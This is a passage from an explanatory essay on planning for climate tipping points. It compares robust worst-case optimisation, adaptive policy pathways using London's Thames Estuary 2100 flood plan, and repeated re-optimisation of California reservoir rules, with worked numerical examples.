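The standard calculation can also assume worse conditions than any that could actually occur. Suppose tipping could bring either drought or floods. In the dry regime, releasing water generously earns 0.2 and holding it back earns 0.6. In the flood regime, they earn 0.8 and 0.3. The calculation takes the worst case for each action separately, so it recommends always holding water back, which guarantees 0.3. Alternating between the two actions would guarantee more, averaging 0.4 in the dry regime and 0.55 in the flood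 regime. The calculation doesn't count this gain because it allows the region to be dry whenever the operator releases water and flooded whenever the operator holds it back. It also allows the dynamics to change every year, so a long run of good years doesn't narrow the range of possible dynamics unless the analyst revises it.

### Plans with switching points

Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method Haasnoot and co-workers set out in 2013, let planners postpone some of their decisions. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would stop being good enough, and which measures could replace it. They map the possible sequences of measures, choose the first steps and keep the later ones open. They also choose which quantities to monitor (signposts) and the values at which work on the next measure must begin (switching points).

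The advantage depends on how long that work takes. In the earlier storage example, building immediately costs £10 million in every future. Suppose the authority instead spends £1 million on land and designs, and builds only if a signpost reaches its switching point. If the region stays wet, the authority spends only the £1 million. If the region turns dry and the storage is ready in time, it spends £11 million. If half of the £100 million in losses occurs before the storage is ready, the total cost is £61 million.

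If storage is always ready in time, waiting costs less on average unless the chance of a dry regime exceeds 90%. If storage is always that late, waiting costs less on average only when the chance is below 15%.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's flood plan is a well-documented use of pathways. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates in the east of the city, closes to keep out storm tides. The barrier, other gates, and 330 km of walls and embankments together protect about 1.4 million people.

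Reeder and Ranger explain in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world* that the planners began with the weaknesses of the defences instead of climate projections. The planners identified the water levels at which the walls would reach their limit, the barrier would no longer stop a 1-in-1,000-year surge, and even a modified barrier would fail. They set an outer limit of 5 m of sea-level rise, beyond which London in its present form would be difficult to protect. They then listed measures for each threshold, linked them into routes, and compared the routes under the most likely rise and faster ones.

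The planners thought extreme water levels would most likely rise by 90 cm by 2100. They first tested the routes against a rise of 4.2 m, then reduced this upper figure to 2.7 m after further modelling. Their near-term recommendations stayed the same, which is some evidence that the early steps were robust. Reeder worked for the Environment Agency, the public body behind the plan, so this isn't an outside assessment.

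The plan's decision points are set by counting back from the date when new defences will be needed. According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the existing barrier will stop giving the required protection in about 2070, so its upgrade or replacement has to be working by then. GIZ (2024), the German development agency, gives a lead time of 20 to 30 years for major changes to the defences. Counting back 30 years from 2070 gives 2040, the current deadline for choosing what to do. The Environment Agency moved the deadline forward from 2050 to leave time for planning and approval, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

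If projections change, the Environment Agency changes the dates for raising the defences but not the heights they must reach. It checks its indicators every five years and revises the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

To keep its options open, the agency must hold rights to the land each one would need until it chooses, and demand for land in the estuary is very high. But waiting saves money. The agency expects to need a barrier with locks and a second set of gates by 2120, and has found that current projections of sea-level rise do not justify building one now.

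The deadline for raising the walls upstream of the barrier also shows why the choice of signpost matters. The barrier needs time for maintenance, so the agency wants to keep closures to an average of 50 a year or fewer. Higher walls upstream would reduce closures by letting higher tides through. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first ten years, found no statistically significant increase in closures. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes simulations of future closures that included tidal cycles, storm surges and forecasting errors. Because of the results, the agency brought the deadline forward from 2065 to 2050, which it would not have done if it had waited for a significant trend in closures.

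### When the lead time is too long

Suppose planners expect the sea to rise by 10 mm a year, close to the average in the highest official UK projection for this century. If a new barrier takes 30 years to complete, they have to start it when the water is 30 cm below the old barrier's limit. If the sea then rises by 20 mm a year, it reaches that limit in 15 years, and London has less protection than intended for the next 15 years. If the yearly chance of a flood rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 in those years, the chance of at least one flood during that period would rise from 1.5% to 14%.

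In general, the gap is

lead time × (1 − expected rate / actual rate)

A five-year review cycle can add to the gap, because the agency may not recognise the faster rise at once. Temporary measures can reduce the gap, such as raising walls or accepting more closures and a less reliable barrier.

London may already face a gap, though no climate tipping point has caused it. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), the plan's main web page, lists the latest monitoring review, a 15-year review whose summary was added on 6 August 2026. That month, the Financial Times reported that senior agency officials had told ministers the Thames Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because its gates are closing more often than expected. A new barrier would cost at least £20 billion and could take 30 years to build, according to The Greenwich Wire (2026), which relayed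 the report.

Counting back 30 years from those dates gives 2020 to 2030, so the 2040 deadline would be at least ten years too late. Even a decision at the end of 2026 might not produce a working barrier until 2056. The agency replied publicly that it is actively assessing options, including replacement. In PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding*, the flood scientist Hannah Cloke also favours deciding before 2040, noting that the original barrier opened 31 years after the 1953 flood that prompted it.

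The temporary measures are uncertain too. Rosanes writes in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that closures may reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for the upstream walls. Some officials doubt that the work on those walls is feasible, because so many landowners would have to take part. The agency maintains only 12% of the estuary's fixed defences.

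Sea level could rise much faster after 2100 if ice sheets collapse. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) reports a study by the Met Office and the University of Bristol that projects the sea around Britain will rise by 0.4 to 0.6 m by 2100. In the study's "reasonable worst-case scenario", with unstable ice sheets, the rise exceeds 15 m by 2300. A rise from 0.6 m to 15 m in 200 years would average about 7 cm a year, or more than 2 m in the 30 years it might take to build one barrier.

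Hall, Harvey and Manning extended the pathways to 2300 in *Adaptation thresholds and pathways for tidal flood risk management in London*. At some point, the movable barrier would need pumps beside it to drain the river. Later, the only workable defence would be to close the barrier permanently and pump out the river's entire flow. Even these measures may not be enough for a sea-level rise three times the 5 m limit.

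### Re-optimising reservoir rules in California

Reservoir release rules take far less time to change than barriers, so operators can revise them repeatedly. *Continuous re-optimization of reservoir policies as an adaptation to climate change* (2022) tests repeated revision for several reservoirs in the Sacramento–San Joaquin basin. A computer recalculates the rules at fixed intervals of 1 to 20 years, using only the most recent 5 to 50 years of observations. Water supply was more reliable than under the historical rules, although the conference abstract gives no figures.

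Choosing a window involves a trade-off between adapting quickly and adapting correctly, as the dam example shows. In the table, the true refill probability drops from 0.8 to 0.2 and, as before, the operator should hold water back once the estimate is below 0.6.

| Window | Years until the average estimate falls to 0.6 | Chance of wrongly holding back while the region is wet |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.7 | 5.8% |
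| 15 years | 5 | 1.8% |
| 50 years | 17 | 0.03% |

Recalculating only every 20 years would add ten years to the delay on average.

Updating reservoir rules on a fixed schedule can also mean updating them unnecessarily or too late. In *Adaptation Triggers and Indicator Interpretability for Dynamic Reoptimization of Reservoir Control Policies*, Sunkara, Herman and Giuliani (2026) therefore had a computer learn when to update the rules for California's Oroville Reservoir. An inner policy sets releases from the water level, the day of the year and a five-day inflow forecast. An outer policy tracks the climate, water demand and the reservoir's recent performance, and triggers a recalculation of the rules when these indicators cross thresholds. The researchers optimised both policies together on some climate projections and tested them on others.

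The resulting policies did as well as the historical rules or better, including in the unseen projections. The gain was modest, but it came without new construction. Demand, flood costs and average yearly flow had the most influence on when to recalculate.

Both studies took their future scenarios from climate-model projections, and neither abstract mentions a test of abrupt regime change. The results therefore support re-optimisation mainly under gradual trends and ordinary variability. After a tipping point was crossed, every window would at first contain mostly data from before the change, and the Oroville thresholds would be applied to conditions unlike those used to set them.

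### Objections and replies

Critics worry that robust planning leads to excessive caution. Herman and colleagues warn that it tends to favour fixed measures built soon, which can lead to costly overdesign. One reply is to compare regrets instead of worst outcomes. In the storage example, the maximum regret is £90 million for never building and £10 million for building now, so the storage is still worth building. If the storage cost £60 million, the maximum regret would be £40 million for never building and £60 million for building now. The authority would then not build, although a planner who looked only at the worst outcome still would. Another reply is to build in stages, as the Thames planners do.

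All these methods depend on which futures the analyst includes. If the dam operator had tested only refill probabilities of 0.5 and above, the generous release would have met the 0.45 minimum every time. Starting from the system's limits, as in London, reduces this problem, because a new projection changes when the defences fail but not the water level at which they fail. That works when planners know what kind of change to expect, but a plan built around rising water would help little in a drought. Adaptive planning requires even more of the analyst, as Herman and colleagues note, because its results depend on the order of events as well as their severity.

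The most serious objection to relying on triggers for tipping points seems to be that they may come too late. Changes in rainfall or river flow can take decades to detect, and an early warning of tipping may never come. Planners can respond by monitoring causes instead of effects, using projections as the Thames planners did for barrier closures, and shortening lead times by securing land and designs in advance. These measures help with sea-level rise, but not with a change whose causes nobody can measure well enough to set a trigger.

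There has also been very little evaluation of how well pathways work in practice, according to research cited by Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2018). The Thames plan has shown that an agency can move deadlines forward without redesigning everything, but its most expensive decision is still to come.

### Which method for which kind of tipping?

The choice of method depends on whether the decision can be reversed, as well as whether the tipping can. A dam operator can change a release rule next season even if the region never becomes wet again, so it is reasonable to re-optimise often, preferably with a rule for the dry regime already prepared. Re-optimising often also suits cases where the tipping is reversible and mistakes do little harm.

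Pathways suit adaptation to slow, irreversible changes such as the loss of an ice sheet, as long as the sea rises only a little in the time it takes to build the next defence. A pathway meant to prevent the loss needs a switching point based on warming instead of sea level, because the collapse would show up in sea level too late to stop it.

Agents have to choose most of their protection against fast, irreversible tipping in advance. At the low end of estimates, an AMOC collapse would take 15 years, half the time London may need for a new barrier. If an agent's own actions can cause the collapse and the agent can justify an upper limit on its probability, the agent can use a robust Markov decision process to judge whether caution is worth what the agent gives up for it. Without such a limit, testing options across many possible futures is more transparent, because it shows which assumptions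 the choice depends on. Cheap options that are useful whether or not the system tips, such as plans for a food shortage, are the most likely to pass these tests.
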